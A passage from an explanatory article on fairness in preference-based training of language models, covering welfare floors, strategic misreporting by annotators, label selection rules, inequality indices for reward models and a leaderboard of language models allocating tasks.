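| Sum, with nobody below 0 | 75% of the time | 1.25 | 0 | 1.25 |

The model always chooses the humorous answer in both cases. The floor has the same effect as raising Bob's Pareto weight from 1 to 1.5. At that weight, Ann's gain of 3 from a unit of detail equals Bob's weighted loss, and the floor then determines how often the model gives the detailed answer.

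Wojtowicz and colleagues prove in general that every floor that changes the outcome is equivalent to some extra weight on the person it protects. Max-min is the case where the developer sets the floor as high as possible. A developer can therefore publish both the floor and the weight it implies, and an unexpectedly large weight would be a sign that the floor requires large sacrifices from everyone else.

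The method was tested on choices by 2,387 annotators from the Community Alignment dataset, with each answer described by 15 features. Pooled training and maximising total welfare each left some annotators worse off than random answers would have. Welfare floors prevented this, but average welfare fell further as the floors rose. Most of the drop was due to a small number of people whose preferences conflicted with everyone else's.

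The floor protects only the part of a person's welfare that the 15 features capture. Each annotator's preferences come from a Bradley–Terry fit to her own choices, so consistent choosers can again look as though they feel more strongly. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that whoever sets the weights and floors has considerable power, and they leave open who should set them.

### When groups misreport

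A group can also gain by misreporting its utilities. Under the sum, beginners who doubled their reported utilities would change the policy from X to Y and raise their own utility from 2 to 5. Under max-min, experts who halved theirs would change the policy from Z to Y and get 6 instead of 5.2. Neither misreport would change the policy chosen under the product, but a group could still lie about its ranking of the policies or about how well off it was to begin with.

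Zhong and colleagues assume honest feedback, and cite later work by Thomas Kleine Buening and colleagues showing that methods like Zhong's can reward lying. Kim and colleagues allow for lying but limit what it can achieve, so that a group making up a share w of the population can never get its favourite answer more than (1 + w)/2 of the time, or 60% for a group of one fifth. In the film experiment, lying raised the probability of a group's favourite by an average of 6.1 percentage points under RLHF, 1.2 under Nash learning and 0.09 under one version of the proportional method.

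Wojtowicz and colleagues describe rules under which nobody can gain by lying. In one, the developer draws a person at random for each question and gives the answer that person prefers. This doesn't require a separate model for each person, because one model that varies its answers can have the same average effect. Pooled training comes close to this rule when annotators reliably pick what they prefer and the model gives answers at the rates the fit predicts. Developers usually optimise further than that, so the model almost always gives the answer that a narrow majority prefers.

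Preventing misreporting can lower total welfare, however. A random draw between experts and beginners gives X half the time and Z half the time, for average utilities of 7.6 and 3.6. Y is nobody's favourite, so the model never follows it. The loss in total welfare can be arbitrarily large when a small group has a strong preference and nearly everyone else has a weak preference the other way. The loss was limited in all four datasets Wojtowicz and colleagues examined, which covered kidney allocation, food donations, the Moral Machine and Community Alignment. In an earlier draft, they judged that misreporting was not yet a major issue for chatbots but would probably matter more as algorithms made more consequential decisions. If so, full protection against misreporting may not yet be worth the loss in welfare for an ordinary assistant.

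### Whose preferences to collect next

A developer can also apply a welfare rule before training, when deciding whom to ask for labels. Human labels are expensive, so some developers buy them for only some comparisons and use a language model to predict each person's preferences. The predictions are less accurate for some people than for others.

Ding and colleagues (October 2026) define a person's utility as the accuracy of the labels that represent her. They put these utilities into the isoelastic formula and repeatedly buy the label they estimate will raise W the most. The estimated gain is roughly the expected improvement in accuracy, times the person's Pareto weight, times (u + 0.5)^(ρ−1), where u is her current utility.

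They tested this on simulated people with synthetic preferences, obtaining true labels for 20% of the comparisons. They also chose a tenth of the people at random as a target group, representing users whom a particular application might favour. The table gives label accuracy, as a percentage, for the simulated Africans.

| Method | Everyone | Worst-served tenth | Target group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human labels | 81.9 | 77.1 | 81.0 |
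| Labels bought at random | 85.5 | 81.8 | 84.9 |
| Equal weights, ρ = 1 | 90.4 | 87.5 | 90.4 |
| Double weight on the target group, ρ = −5 | 90.2 | 87.1 | 94.4 |

The worst-served tenth did slightly worse in the last row, even with a ρ of −5, which sounds strongly egalitarian. The utilities are close together, and adding 0.5 to each makes them closer in relative terms. A person with a utility of 0.77 therefore gets only about a quarter more priority than one with 0.82, while membership of the target group doubles a person's priority. With equal weights, lowering ρ from 1 to −5 did help the worst-served tenth, but by at most 0.29 percentage points.

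Training on the selected labels recovered 75–86% of the gain in average accuracy that a full set of true labels would have brought. The choice of welfare rule mattered much less at this stage. In the two collections where Ding and colleagues varied the rule, each measure of the trained model's accuracy for people in the training data changed by at most 0.13 percentage points. Most of the benefit came from finding labels the language model was likely to get wrong. Accurate labels don't guarantee a person any particular level of welfare, since a developer can represent that person's preferences perfectly and still give them no weight.

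### Indices of unequal accuracy

Economists' measures of income inequality can show whether a reward model predicts some people better than others. The Gini coefficient is the average gap between two randomly drawn people, divided by twice the mean, so it is 0 when everyone is equal. It is 0.33 for X and 0.05 for Y.

The Atkinson index is closer to the welfare rules. One version is 1 minus the ratio of the geometric mean of the utilities to their ordinary mean. For X, this is 1 − 4.47/6, or about 0.25. Nash welfare would be the same if both groups had 4.47, about a quarter less than the current mean. Other versions correspond to other values of ρ, and the most extreme compares the worst-off person's utility with the mean.

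*From Efficiency to Equity* (Gowaikar, Berard and colleagues, 2025) applies the Gini and Atkinson indices to preference models, including PickScore, which predicts which of two generated images a person will prefer. Among people who appeared in its training data and had more than 20 test comparisons, PickScore was 65.4% accurate, compared with 51.3% for the general model it started from, and the Gini coefficient fell from 0.11 to 0.08. But the gap in accuracy between the best-served and worst-served person was 92 percentage points. The Atkinson index at its most inequality-averse setting was 0.95, which implies that the model was right only about 3% of the time for the worst-served person. An average-based index such as the Gini can therefore be low even when the model predicts almost the opposite of what someone wants.

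These indices are less suitable as objectives because they can improve when everyone is worse off. If two people's prediction errors rise from 0.1 and 0.3 to 0.7 and 0.9, the Gini coefficient of their errors falls from 0.25 to 0.06. Something similar may have happened when Gowaikar and colleagues predicted 1,000 people's ratings of jokes. One way of rescaling the ratings lowered the Gini coefficient from 0.14 to 0.10, but the average squared error rose from 0.27 to 0.89, and the largest gap between two people nearly tripled. Some of the increase may come from the rescaling.

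A developer also can't calculate any of these indices without knowing which annotator supplied each label. Gowaikar and colleagues list several widely used datasets that omit this information, including Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They recommend releasing anonymous annotator identifiers.

### Models that allocate resources themselves

A model that has to distribute something will follow some pattern even if its developer states no rule. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested 20 language models from 2025 by having each assign a long series of tasks to 12 smaller models. They treated a task as a job opportunity, so a recipient with more tasks was better off. Each tested model's score was its efficiency (the number of correct answers relative to their cost) multiplied by its equality (1 minus the Gini coefficient of the task distribution).

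| Allocator | Equality | Efficiency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest tasks so far goes next | 0.959 | 38.9 | 36.5 |
| Most efficient recipients only | 0.250 | 122.2 | 31.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324, the best language model | 0.594 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
| Random assignment | 0.817 | 33.8 | 27.6 |
| GPT-5-High, the worst language model | 0.415 | 44.3 | 18.0 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the models have a strong utilitarian orientation. All of the models distributed tasks less equally than random assignment, which outscored 15 of the 20. But a good utilitarian should also have been efficient, and no model's efficiency exceeded 70, far below the simple rule's 122. Some models relied too heavily on the recipients' initial ratings and gave too little weight to their later performance. The models also saw only the three most recent rounds, which would make it hard for anyone to keep a fair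 or efficient balance over about 100 rounds.

The models' priorities were easy to change. When Shi and colleagues limited DeepSeek-V3-0324 to one sentence of reasoning, its equality score fell from 0.59 to 0.45. Threatening the models with penalties for inequality raised equality by 0.08 on average and lowered efficiency by about 6 points. All 20 models scored lower than a simple rule that gives the next task to whoever has had the fewest, so a developer who wants a particular distribution would do better to program it directly.
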